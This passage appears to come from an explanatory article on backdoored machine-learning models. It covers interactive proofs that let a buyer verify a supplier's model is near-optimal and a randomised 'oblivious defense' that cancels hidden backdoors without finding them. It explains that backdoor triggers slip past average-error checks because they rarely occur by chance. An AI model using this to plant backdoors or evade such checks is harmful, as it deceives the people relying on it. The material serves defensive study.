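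Small readable models are safe from the first construction because their inputs are too small to hold a signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and six yes-or-no answers hold only 6 bits.

### Checking that a model is nearly as good as possible

Even without a backdoor, a supplier may deliver a poor model and claim that nothing better exists. The buyer needs only about 4,600 random cases to estimate the model's error rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. But confirming that no other model of the same type would do much better seems to require training one. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that the buyer can sometimes avoid that training by having the supplier provide evidence.

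Suppose a supplier's rule flags patients as likely to die if their level of some substance is at or above a single cutoff. The supplier also names a value *a* such that 8% of all patients are below *a* and die, and another 8% are at or above *a* and survive. A cutoff above *a* misses every death in the first group, and a cutoff at or below *a* wrongly flags everyone in the second, so every possible cutoff errs on at least 8% of patients. Setting the cutoff at *a* errs on 16%, at most twice the error rate of the best cutoff. To verify this, the buyer only has to check the two percentages on a fresh sample, without searching for a better cutoff.

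For rules with a separate cutoff for each of *d* groups, the number of cases needed for learning grows in proportion to *d*, while the number needed for checking grows roughly with the square root of *d*. With 10,000 groups, checking takes about a hundredth as many cases, ignoring constants. For at least one family of models, though, checking takes almost as much data as learning. No such checking protocol yet covers the large neural networks that people use.

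A buyer who draws the sample independently will catch a supplier who lies about the percentages. But this guarantee covers only average error, so a model with a backdoor can still pass, because the inputs that trigger the backdoor hardly ever occur by chance.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes cancel a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The method relies on the correct answers following a known pattern.

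In a simplified version, the correct answer *f*(*x*) is a weighted sum of the inputs, in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. For any *r*, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). An attacker may have prepared *x*, so the user picks *r* at random, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r* instead, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question taken alone is completely random, so the attacker can't steer either one to a trigger by choosing *x*. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, including every trigger, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this five times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in 10,000.

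The researchers prove versions of this for ordinary numbers, when the right answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and a stronger one that produces a clean model for another family of functions. None of these methods needs access to the model's weights, so they hold even against a generator that deliberately conceals a backdoor. But they require the right answers to follow such a pattern, and few developers could show that deaths or loan defaults follow one closely enough.
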